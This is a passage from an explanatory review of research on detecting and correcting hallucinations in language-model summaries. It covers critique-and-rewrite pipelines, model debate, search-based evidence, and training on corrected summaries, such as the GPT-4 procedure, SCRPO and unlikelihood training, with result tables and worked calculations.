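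3. **Refine.** A language model receives all the critiques together and edits the summary, changing as little as possible.

One summary said that NASA's Curiosity rover would study the geology and climate of Mars. The critic's feedback was that the source only mentioned the landing, and it suggested "touch down on Mars on August 6th" instead. The repair is sensible, though a bit repetitive because the summary had already mentioned an August landing.

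Wadhwa and colleagues compared the pipeline with three simpler methods. In direct rewriting, a single prompt tells the model to fix any inconsistencies, or to copy the summary if there are none. The other two methods have two steps. One drops the detector, so the critic comments on every sentence and may answer "no error". The other keeps the detector but drops the critique, so the rewriter receives a signal that something is wrong but no description of the error.

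The experiments used 267 short summaries of broadcast interviews from TofuEval and 272 longer summaries from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4 scored as more faithful after the rewrite than before.

| Method | Interviews: Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | UltraChat: Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewriting | 1% | 11% | 13% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
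| Critique, rewrite | 0% | 1% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Detect, rewrite | 7% | 9% | 19% | 2% | 3% | 19% |
| Detect, critique, rewrite | 13% | 17% | 21% | 7% | 14% | 18% |

The small models did best with all three steps, though Llama 2 made 9% of the UltraChat summaries worse, more than it improved. GPT-4 did about as well without the detector. Its AlignScore gains were the same with and without the detector on the interviews, and slightly larger without it on UltraChat.

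The near-zero results for the small models without a detector come from a training problem. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned these models on GPT-4's critiques, and for this method they added an equal number of sound sentences labelled "no error". The models learned to answer "no error" to almost everything, including 99% of the sentences in which human annotators had noted an error. The comparison is therefore partly with a poorly trained baseline, and a better-trained small model might manage without the detector too.

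With direct rewriting, GPT-4 left 87% of the UltraChat summaries unchanged, although only about a quarter were free of errors by the paper's count. When MiniCheck picked out the faulty summaries and GPT-4 was prompted only to remove the inconsistencies, GPT-4 left 24% unchanged, and the share of improved summaries rose from 6% to 19%. GPT-4 could evidently repair many of these summaries without a critique once MiniCheck had identified which ones were faulty.

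Weaker rewriters benefit from more detailed feedback. When Llama 3 received only the location of each error, its interview summaries gained 0.19 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4, compared with 0.39 when it also received the reason and a suggested fix. Location alone still helps. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini had up to three attempts to correct wrong solutions to problems. It corrected 19.9% of them when a detector had marked the suspicious words, significantly more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

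Wadhwa and colleagues did not rate the faithfulness of their final summaries by hand, but they did check 50 rewrites to see whether the rewriter had followed the critique. GPT-4 carried out 92% of the suggestions, Llama 3 carried out 96% and Llama 2 only 69%. The better rewriters therefore usually follow the critique, which is a problem when the critique is bad. In one summary, about an anthrax scare, the critic flagged the number of cases nationwide as missing from the document, but suggested replacing "one of over 40 cases nationwide" with "over 40 cases nationwide". The rewriter made the change, which kept the number and left a sentence that no longer made sense.

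MiniCheck is the weakest part of the pipeline. On the interview summaries, it flagged 64% of the faulty sentences, and only 54% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-4 critiqued only the flagged sentences. Its critiques identified the error that human annotators had noted in 61% of all faulty sentences, nearly all of the 64% that MiniCheck passed on. Without MiniCheck, GPT-4 identified the error in 76%, so MiniCheck was filtering out errors that GPT-4 could have identified.

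A critic finds fault with correct sentences when no detector checks them first. GPT-4 changed 92% of the interview summaries without the MiniCheck detector, compared with 49% when it used MiniCheck. More than half of the original summaries had no errors.

### Two models in debate

*MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the same three steps but used two models for each. The pair was either GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or two copies of one of them. Each model first answers alone, then reads the other's answer and reasoning and may revise its own. This continues until they agree or have debated for ten rounds.

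For detection the answer is just yes or no. Wan and colleagues measured it by *balanced accuracy*, which counts faulty and sound sentences equally however many there are of each:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faulty sentences flagged}}{\text{all faulty sentences}} + \frac{\text{sound sentences passed}}{\text{all sound sentences}}\right)$$

Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are faulty. A checker that passes everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A checker that flags 14 of the 20 faulty sentences and passes 67 of the 80 sound ones has a balanced accuracy of about 77%.

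The mixed pair scored 74.3% on MediaSum, the interview dataset Wadhwa and colleagues had used, and 80.2% on MeetingBank, a set of council meetings. Claude alone scored 72.7% and 77.7%, and MiniCheck scored 72.8% and 69.8%. Pairing a model with a copy of itself made almost no difference.

The debate seems to have contributed very little. The models agreed on 751 sentences from the start, with a balanced accuracy of 76.2%. They settled another 50 after one round of debate, with a balanced accuracy of 52.7%, and accuracy on the last 12 was at chance or worse. Chance is 50% here, because when two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right.

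The mixed pair's advantage over Claude may be partly luck as well. Other percentages in the paper suggest that the MediaSum test contained 64 faulty sentences. If so, catching one more adds 0.8 points, and the 1.6-point gain is equivalent to catching two more.

Debate is harder to organise for critiques and rewrites, since two models will never write exactly the same text. Wan and colleagues tried two solutions. In *free rewriting*, each model revises its own text after reading the other's. In *choosing*, the candidates stay as they are and the models debate which is best. Here are the MiniCheck scores for the rewriting step, averaged over the two datasets, where the original summaries scored 78.3 out of 100:

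| Rewriters | One model alone | Choosing | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude | 82.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | – | 83.4 | 81.4 |

Choosing is safer than free rewriting, which removed most of the Claude pair's improvement. But even the best debate added only 0.6 points over a single GPT-4o. Wan and colleagues also tested whether models can choose the one faithful summary from a set, and a Claude pair beat a single Claude by 7.7 points on MediaSum. Their scores, 92.3% and 84.6%, match 12 and 11 correct answers out of 13, so the difference is probably one summary.

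Debating with another model can also make a model's answers worse. When GPT-4o debated with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Llama changed its answer to match GPT-4o's in about 82% of their disagreements. In the other 18%, Llama's arguments led GPT-4o to a wrong answer.

The critique results give the clearest evidence that the pipeline misses errors mainly at the detection step. When the critic was given the faulty sentences, its critique matched the error noted by human annotators in 95 to 99% of cases. When the mixed pair had to find the faulty sentences first, the figure was 67 to 70%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 29% of faulty sentences that the detector missed. The best pair correctly described the error in about 98% of the faulty sentences that reached the critic.

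GPT-4o decided whether two critiques described the same error, so these percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers repeated the task on 50 examples. Agreement was 0.80 between the two researchers and 0.61 between them and GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Is detection the bottleneck?

If the detector loses 29% of the errors and the critic only 2% of the rest, detection looks like the step that limits the loop. One would then expect the finished summaries to depend heavily on it. Wan and colleagues' best recipe uses the mixed pair for detection, two Claudes for critiques and two GPT-4os for rewriting, choosing between candidates in the last two steps. The MiniCheck scores for the finished summaries were:

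| Pipeline | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Direct rewriting by GPT-4o | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Detection and rewriting | 77.8 | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| Critique and rewriting | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| All three steps, GPT-4o alone | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| All three steps, full recipe | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

On MeetingBank, direct rewriting lowers the score from 82.1 to 76.9, while the full recipe raises it to 87.4. In this table, the critique matters more than the detector. Removing the detector from the full recipe lowers the score by only 0.7 points on each dataset, while removing the critique lowers it by between 3 and 6 points and leaves the MeetingBank summaries slightly worse than the originals.

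I think the two results are compatible, because a critic that reads every sentence is also doing detection. 

Without a separate detector, the critic receives the errors that the detector would have missed. It also receives every sound sentence, with a prompt to explain what is wrong with each one, so it will probably invent some errors. In the example with 100 sentences, adding the detector keeps 6 of the 20 errors from the critic but prevents needless edits to 67 sound sentences. The scores suggest that these two effects roughly cancel out. The loop is then limited by how well the model, whichever one does the detecting, can tell faulty sentences from sound ones, and a separate detection step doesn't help much unless the detector is good.

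A direct test would replace the detector with the human labels and run the rest of the pipeline. Wan and colleagues did this for the critiques but not for the finished summaries, so their results don't show how much a perfect detector would improve them.

The MiniCheck scores also need some caution, because a checker makes mistakes of its own. A GPT-4 judge gave the MeetingBank summaries 3.6 out of 5 both before and after direct rewriting, so by that measure direct rewriting did no harm. Summaries from the full recipe scored 3.9, and those from GPT-4o in all three roles scored 4.0. To check the GPT-4 judge, Wan and colleagues had people rate only 25 summaries, and the correlation with its scores was a moderate 0.46. Neither they nor Wadhwa and colleagues measured coverage. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, the UltraChat summaries that GPT-4 edited with all three steps shrank from 235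 words to 202 on average, so some of the repair came from deleting text.

A loop can let the detector check a summary more than once. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had one model score a summary from 1 to 5 and edit it until it scored 5, for up to five rounds. They report about a 50% improvement between the first round and the last. The loop still depends on its critic, though, and with this scale the critics' balanced accuracy on CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 65–75%, no better than that of the detectors above.

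Lee and colleagues found that locating an error helped the editor more than identifying its type. Asking the editor to quote the faulty words before editing raised the summaries' score on QAFactEval, a measure based on questions and answers, from 2.55 to 2.71. Asking it to name the type of error instead lowered the score to 2.46.

Some kinds of error are harder to detect than others. Ramnath and colleagues found that all their model judges struggled with sentences that changed the meaning of what a speaker had said, possibly because the models accept such changes more readily than the annotators did. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) reports that detectors had the most trouble with missing information, which makes sense because an omission leaves no words in the summary to check.

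### Search results as evidence

Another way to help the checker is to give it more evidence. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, tested two systems, Chain-of-Verification and RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), that write questions about a summary, look up the answers and revise the summary to match. RARR's prompt includes six worked examples of small edits. The summaries came from SummEdits, a benchmark in which researchers planted errors by changing a few words. Both systems used GPT-4o mini, and a model judge scored the results out of 100.

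| Evidence | RARR: factuality | RARR: overall | Chain-of-Verification: factuality | Chain-of-Verification: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 62 | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| Google snippets | 56 | 67 | 50 | 56 |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 69 | 46 | 49 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 60 | 42 | 47 |
| The source article | 67 | 75 | 63 | 70 |

Using the source article gave clearly better results than using any of the three search engines. For RARR, searching the web gave lower factuality scores than relying on the model's memory. Full web pages did worse than snippets, apparently because they contained more irrelevant text.

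Material from search results also ends up in the corrected summary. One SummEdits item is about the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up, on fraud charges. The planted errors were the words "triumphant" and "thriving", used to describe the company. Using Bing, RARR changed these to "ailing" and "struggling" and left the rest mostly unchanged. Chain-of-Verification also corrected the errors, but it added the founder's name and said that the company had closed and its chairman had left. It also reported the arrest and then said there was no news about it. Twenty-five computer science students rated ten summaries from each system against the correct versions, giving RARR an average of 68 out of 100 and Chain-of-Verification 54.

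The chairman's departure may well be true, and useful to a reader interested in Ozy Media, but adding it makes the summary less faithful if the article doesn't mention it. The New Zealand election report shows two ways that outside evidence can make a summary more factual but less faithful. A web search would confirm that Helen Clark led the Labour Party, so the checker would keep that statement even though the report doesn't contain it. The search would also find that National ended up with 48 seats, so the rewriter might replace the 49 that the report gives.

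Replacing "49" with the final count is reasonable if the reader wants to know what happened in the election, especially if the source is old or unreliable, but wrong if the reader wants to know what the report said. A system could also leave "49" in the summary and add a note that the final count was different.

### A jury of models

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) combines outside evidence with several models. Qwen-Plus splits the summary into claims and does the rewriting. Two other models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, assess each claim using the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the openings of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results.

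Xie and Ni describe the ideal rewrite $\hat{S}$ of a summary $S$ as the candidate $S'$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{NED}(S',S) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{Sem}(S',S) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathcal{H}(S' \mid D,\mathcal{E})$$

where $D$ is the source document and $\mathcal{E}$ is the collected evidence. The terms are:

- $\mathrm{NED}(S',S)$ is the edit distance, roughly the share of characters that the rewrite changes. It is 0 if nothing changes.
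- $\mathrm{Sem}(S',S)$ is the similarity in meaning between the rewrite and the original, as measured by an embedding model. It has a minus sign because higher is better.
- $\mathcal{H}(S' \mid D,\mathcal{E})$ is the contradiction score of the worst claim. Each juror rates each claim from 0 (the evidence fully supports it) to 1 (the evidence fully contradicts it). The claim's score is the jurors' average, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the highest score of any claim.
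- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive weights that set how much each term counts.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the worst claim in a summary scores 0.9. Leaving the summary alone gives $0 - 1 + 0.9 = -0.1$. A rewrite that changes 5% of the characters, keeps a similarity of 0.98 and brings the worst claim down to 0.1 gives $0.05 - 0.98 + 0.1 = -0.83$, so the rewrite is preferred because its total is lower. If the worst claim had scored 0.1 from the start, leaving the summary alone would give $-0.9$, which is lower than $-0.83$, and the same edit would not be worth making.

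The system rewrites any claim that scores above 0.5 and checks again, for up to three rounds, rather than searching for the minimum. This rule lets many doubtful claims through. If one juror scores a claim 0.9 and the other scores it 0.1, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays. A claim with no evidence gets 0.5 by default, so it stays too. Because the scale measures contradiction, a made-up detail that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts may also pass.

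In a test on 100 SummEdits summaries, 57 of them faulty, the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82. The system left all 43 sound summaries unchanged, but also most of the faulty ones. According to a separate entailment model, the average probability that a faulty summary agreed with its correct version rose from 21% to 25%, an increase that about three perfect repairs would be enough to produce. The few repairs the system made were close to perfect. Detection was again the problem, more severely than before, because very few faulty summaries reached the rewriter.

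When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B, the system made no edits, and no score changed by more than 2 points. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it seems more likely that the original version was doing very little.

They also report that their system beat RARR with Bing by 22 points on factuality. But they copied RARR's score from Vladika and colleagues instead of running RARR on the same 100 summaries, and on their own scale the uncorrected summaries beat RARR by 21 points.

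The human evaluation looks much better, but it is hard to reconcile with the other results. Three raters scored 50 summaries before and after correction, and average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That rise would require at least five summaries to improve from the worst possible score to the best, or many more to improve modestly. Either this sample had far more edits than the 100 summaries in the main test, or the raters gave different scores to identical texts.

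### Trained editors and correction during writing

Before prompting became the usual approach, researchers trained dedicated editing models. CompEdit deletes names and other entities that don't appear in the source, and another editor, based on the model T0, learned from corrections written by people. In Lee and colleagues' tests, prompted models scored higher than CompEdit on most measures of faithfulness, as expected, since CompEdit handles only one kind of error. Results against the T0 editor were mixed, and only Llama 3.3 70B beat it on both available faithfulness measures.

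A model can also correct a summary while writing it. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoBa, a method for cases where the words already written leave no supported way to continue. For example, if a document describes life with a dog and the summary begins "I live in", the next word has to be a place, but the document doesn't name one. CoBa flags a word if the model gives it a low probability or if its meaning is far from that of every word in the document. It then deletes the word and tries another, going back further if necessary, until it finds something like "I live with my dog".

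With Flan-T5, an older open model, CoBa raised AlignScore on news summaries from 0.765 to 0.821 using probabilities alone, and to 0.865 using both signs. It needs no critique or second draft, but it does need the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also can't distinguish an unsupported word from one that is merely unexpected. The second sign favours words close to those in the document, so part of the gain may come from copying more of the document's wording.

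## Corrected summaries as training data

A correction loop adds several model calls to every summary, and what the checker finds in one document doesn't help with the next. Developers can instead run the loop in advance on a large collection of documents and train a model on the results, so that its first drafts contain fewer errors. Each draft and its corrected version form a *preference pair*, which is two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. People normally do this marking, and having the loop do it is much cheaper, but any mistakes the checker makes go into the training data.

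### The GPT-4 procedure

The best-known example comes from the system card (an account of a model's risks and safety measures) in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To reduce closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 generated its own comparison data:

1. GPT-4 responds to a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the response, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it lists none, the process continues.
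3. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the response and the list, with an instruction to rewrite the response without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the new response, and again has to list all hallucinations. If it lists none, the original and the new response become a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

"Continue" in step 2 presumably means going on to the next prompt, since a response with no listed errors needs no rewriting. The card doesn't specify whether a repeat starts from the latest rewrite or from the original response. Either way, every pair contains one response that GPT-4 flagged and one that it didn't.

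Step 4 adds the second check that was missing when Hu and colleagues' rewriter wrongly described the New Zealand election as a tie. But it is only as reliable as GPT-4's checking, and each repeat gives a faulty rewrite another chance to pass.

The pairs went into the training data for GPT-4's *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how much a typical human labeller would like a given output. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-4 to write outputs with high predicted scores. A model predicts the scores because reinforcement learning needs far more of them than people could supply.

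Suppose the reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x, y)$. The usual training loss for a pair with a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the corrected and original responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the corrected response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the loss, so the reward model learns to score corrected responses above the originals.

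Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the responses share four sentences and differ in the fifth, the reward model has to use something in the fifth sentence to score the better response higher. Ideally, it learns that the prompt doesn't support the original sentence. But the pair doesn't include the list of hallucinations, so the reward model could also learn some other difference between drafts and rewrites. For example, rewrites might be shorter, more hedged or closer to the source's wording.

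### Evidence that the pairs helped GPT-4

OpenAI describes the new responses as free of hallucinations "according to GPT-4" but gives no figure for how often people agreed. The card also omits the number of pairs and their share of the reward model's data.

The card's reported gain from the work on hallucinations is on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose to about 60% from 30% for an earlier version. TruthfulQA consists of general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions, with no source document, so it measures factuality rather than faithfulness, which the loop was meant to improve. OpenAI had also collected ChatGPT answers that users flagged as untrue, along with additional labelled comparisons, and these seem more likely than the loop to have helped on TruthfulQA.

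A more relevant result, reported earlier in the card, is that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal tests of avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher on open-domain ones. But the 29-point gap reflects every difference between the two models, including pre-training and human feedback. GPT-4 was also one of the graders in the closed-domain tests. If it missed the same kinds of errors when grading as when checking the pairs, it would have overlooked the errors that training on the pairs failed to remove.

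The card shows that a leading developer used corrected responses as training data, but it is very weak evidence that they worked, because it reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the loop. Such an experiment would train the same model with and without the pairs and have people check the summaries.

### Critique and revision before GPT-4

A few months earlier, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had used critique and revision to make an Anthropic model less harmful. The model answered a prompt designed to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, and fine-tuned a model to imitate the revisions.

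In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, another model compared them and picked the less harmful one, and a preference model (much the same as a reward model) learned from these choices. The revisions were therefore examples to imitate, whereas in the GPT-4 procedure the revision is one of the two texts compared.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference. These findings probably don't carry over fully to summaries, because a model has to know which number is wrong to correct it, while it can make a rude answer politer without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

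With each round of revision, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell. A similar trade-off might well arise when models correct summaries, since a summary can become more faithful by leaving things out.

### A controlled test at Apple

In SCRPO (Self Critique and Refinement-based Preference Optimization), a method that Hu and colleagues developed at Apple, a model trains on pairs made from its own summaries. The method uses no human-written summaries and no stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes, criticises and rewrites one-sentence summaries, using 10,000 documents from each dataset. For each document:

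1. The model samples a summary.
2. It criticises the summary, producing a hallucination score $s$ and written feedback.
3. If $s > 0$, it rewrites the summary using the feedback.
4. After $N$ rounds of steps 1 to 3, the program builds one pair. The *rejected* summary is the flagged draft with the highest score. The *chosen* summary is the rewrite of the flagged draft with the lowest score.

Suppose three flagged drafts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The 0.6 draft becomes the rejected summary, and the rewrite of the 0.2 draft becomes the chosen one. The chosen summary is likely to be better both because it started from a better draft and because the model corrected it. Unlike the GPT-4 procedure, this procedure doesn't check the rewrite.

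Hu and colleagues tried two ways of computing the score. In the binary version, the model answers yes or no to whether a summary $y$ of a document $x$ contains hallucinated information, and the score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s = \log \frac{\pi(\text{yes} \mid x, y)}{\pi(\text{no} \mid x, y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model before training. The score is above zero when "yes" is more likely than "no". For instance, if "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.3, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

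The fine-grained version is the one from the New Zealand example, the share of a summary's facts that are not entailed. If $z_j$ is the label of fact $f_j$, the score is

$$s = \frac{|\{f_j : z_j \neq \text{entailed}\}|}{|\{f_j\}|}$$

Training uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO compares the probability that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives each summary with the probability that the original model gave it. The margin for a chosen summary $y_c$ and a rejected summary $y_r$ is

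$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

and training maximises the average over all pairs of

$$\log \sigma(m) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The first term rewards the model for moving probability from rejected summaries to chosen ones, and $\beta$ scales the margin. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards the model for giving the chosen summary a high absolute probability.

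The second term is there because the margin can grow even when the model becomes less likely to write the chosen summary. If training makes the chosen summary twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the margin is $\beta \log 4$. The margin is also $\beta \log 4$ if the chosen summary becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

### Training compared with correction at the time of use

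The experiment includes several simpler methods to help show where the improvement comes from. "Critique only" trains on pairs of uncorrected drafts, using the lowest-scoring draft as the chosen summary. "Imitation" trains the model to copy the chosen rewrites without using the rejected drafts. Each cell gives the MiniCheck score, followed by GPT-4's faithfulness rating out of 5. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles, and SAMSum contains chat conversations.

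| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or correction | 0.701 / 4.16 | 0.715 / 4.45 | 0.437 / 4.17 |
| Correction at time of use | 0.722 / 4.23 | 0.746 / 4.48 | 0.470 / 4.21 |
| Training, critique only | 0.738 / 4.33 | 0.752 / 4.53 | 0.487 / 4.32 |
| Training, imitation | 0.735 / 4.23 | 0.763 / 4.53 | 0.498 / 4.27 |
| Training, full SCRPO | 0.761 / 4.38 | 0.806 / 4.65 | 0.523 / 4.42 |

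Full SCRPO scores highest on every dataset, and its gain in MiniCheck score over the untrained model is 2.6 to 2.9 times the gain from correcting summaries at the time of use. Qwen made the training pairs, while MiniCheck and GPT-4 graded the results, which makes the results much better evidence than if Qwen had also graded them.

Rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. Training on pairs of uncorrected drafts produced about 40 to 60% of the MiniCheck improvement, so a model can learn a good deal just from seeing which of its own drafts are better. The form of the critique mattered less. When the rewriter received only the binary score marking the summary as unfaithful, the model still got at least 70% of the improvement.

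Six people also compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for 80 XSum articles. They judged the trained model's summary more faithful in 24% of cases, less faithful in 1%, and tied in 75%. With one verdict per article, that is 19 wins, one loss and 60 ties. If the models were equally faithful, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 25,000 such comparisons.

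Under the instructions, two summaries tied if both contained any unsupported information, regardless of the amount. The trained model therefore won only when its summary had no unsupported information and the other summary had some. If the annotators followed this rule, the share of unfaithful summaries fell by about 23 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how many unfaithful summaries remained, because a tie can mean that both summaries were faithful or that both were unfaithful.

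The annotators found little difference in general quality (31% wins, 28% losses). They didn't compare the trained model with correction at the time of use, so the only evidence that training is better comes from the automatic scores.

### The variant that scored too well

Hu and colleagues tried a simpler way to build pairs. The model writes one draft using beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling one, and the pair consists of this draft and its rewrite. This is the closest of their variants to the GPT-4 procedure. Its MiniCheck scores were 0.828 on XSum and 0.876 on CNN/DailyMail, much higher than the standard method's.

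But relevance, which a model judge rated out of 5, fell to 3.97 on XSum, compared with 4.23 for the standard method and 4.18 for the untrained model. Coherence fell too. The faithfulness measures gave conflicting results. The simpler variant scored higher on MiniCheck and GPT-4's rating on all three datasets, while the standard method scored higher on all three on the consistency score from G-Eval, another model judge.

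One possible explanation is that a draft and its own rewrite differ mainly in what the rewriter removed or softened, so a model trained on the pair learns mainly to say less. In the standard method, the two summaries usually come from different drafts and differ in many other ways. The paper doesn't report how long the summaries were or how much they copied, and either would help test this explanation. Hu and colleagues chose the standard method because it kept the summaries' quality up. That seems right, since choosing by MiniCheck alone would have meant choosing the less relevant summaries.

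### Models too small to teach themselves

Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved on XSum, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion became significantly less faithful. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method requires a minimum model size. A very small model may rank its drafts almost at random, or add new errors when it rewrites them, and so learn to prefer bad summaries.

Small models can learn to write more faithful summaries from labels made by a stronger model. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, improved four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using labels from GPT-4o. The models wrote 111,897 summaries, and GPT-4o marked any words that were inconsistent with the source. It found none in 57% of the summaries. The models learned to imitate these summaries and to avoid the marked words in the others,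 so no summaries were rewritten.

Huang and colleagues compared three methods of training a model to avoid the marked words. Two of these are *gradient ascent*, which minimises $\log p$, and *unlikelihood training*, which minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a marked word. Both push down the word's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability), but the strength of the push is proportional to $1-p$ in gradient ascent and to $p$ in unlikelihood training. Once the model has learned to avoid the word and $p$ has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes at 99% of its maximum strength, while unlikelihood training pushes at 1%.

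This fits what Huang and colleagues observed. Gradient ascent helped slightly when the marked words had a weight of 0.01, but larger weights eventually left the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training was stable up to a weight of 0.7. The third method, *task vector negation*, trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on faulty ones. It then adds the first copy's changes to the original model's parameters and subtracts the second copy's changes.

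On chat conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had a G-Eval consistency score of 4.58 when trained on clean summaries alone, 4.75 with unlikelihood training, and 4.76 with task vector negation. Unlikelihood training raised the score from 4.04 to 4.17 for Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than one of the models that SCRPO damaged.

GPT-4o both marked the training summaries and produced the G-Eval scores. AlignScore, which uses a separate model, also rose for the 8B model, from 0.900 to 0.918 and 0.928. Huang and colleagues leave open how reliable GPT-4o's marks are, and they didn't compare their methods with DPO.

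An example in the paper shows that a method's average score is a poor guide to the quality of a particular summary. In it, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for Tom's birthday, so Robert agrees to pick up the balloons and asks her to text him the address of the store. The model trained with task vector negation, the method with the highest average score, incorrectly wrote that Pam wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, while the model trained with unlikelihood summarized the exchange correctly.

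### Why training might beat correction

SCRPO does better than the loop that produced its training data, which is a little surprising. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because training combines the model's knowledge of faithfulness across thousands of documents, while correction at the time of use treats each document separately.

This is plausible, because a checker that misses an error in one summary may catch a similar one in another, and a model trained on the corrected summaries can learn to avoid both. In Hu and colleagues' example, the loop left the false claim that the Mexican minister had the support of "17 out of 18 member states". The trained model correctly wrote that he claimed 17 of the 18 votes he needed. In an earlier paper, *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), student models learned to imitate the summaries that a faithfulness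 measure had ranked highest, and after two iterations they produced more faithful summaries than the original teacher.

The comparison isn't quite even, though. At the time of use, the model writes one draft and tries once to correct it, while for training it writes several drafts per document and the program selects the extremes. Hu and colleagues didn't test a fairer alternative, in which the model would also write several drafts at the time of use and correct the one with the lowest hallucination score.

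A correction loop changes only the drafts that its checker flags, while training on corrected summaries changes how the model writes every summary. If this training makes the model more cautious in general, or keeps it closer to the document's wording, it will also remove some errors that the checker could not have found.

Results across datasets suggest that the model did learn a general habit of this kind. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail articles scored 0.793 on XSum, higher than the 0.761 of the model trained on XSum itself, though its relevance was slightly lower (4.18 against 4.23). If SCRPO mainly taught the model which details tend to be unsupported in a particular kind of document, training on XSum should have worked best. But the habit doesn't transfer everywhere. A model trained on XSum scored 0.471 on chat conversations, practically the same as correction at the time of use (0.470).

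It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether a model has learned to recognise errors or has become more cautious. An informative test would count both the supported and the unsupported claims in each summary. Only the number of unsupported claims should fall if the model has learned to recognise errors, while both numbers should fall if it has become more cautious.

Correction can contribute more than training. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a model against hallucinations and also inserted corrections into its text as it wrote. The change in the model from training accounted for 10% of the reduction in hallucinations, and the inserted corrections accounted for 35%. The corrections contributed more because they kept the model from building later claims on an early mistake. This benefit is probably smaller for a one-sentence summary, which has little room for one error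 to lead to another.

### Discharge summaries for patients

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) also compares training with correction. Models turned doctors' notes on a hospital stay into a plain summary for the patient. A detector marked suspicious passages, and the model revised them until the detector found nothing or the process reached the maximum number of rounds. Each original summary and its revision then became a training pair for DPO.

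They used two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies and flags those without support. The other was a language model with detailed instructions based on MedAlign, a set of annotation guidelines. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the errors. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported additions | Contradictions and false facts | Total |
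|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on clinicians' own summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Self-correction without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Correction with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
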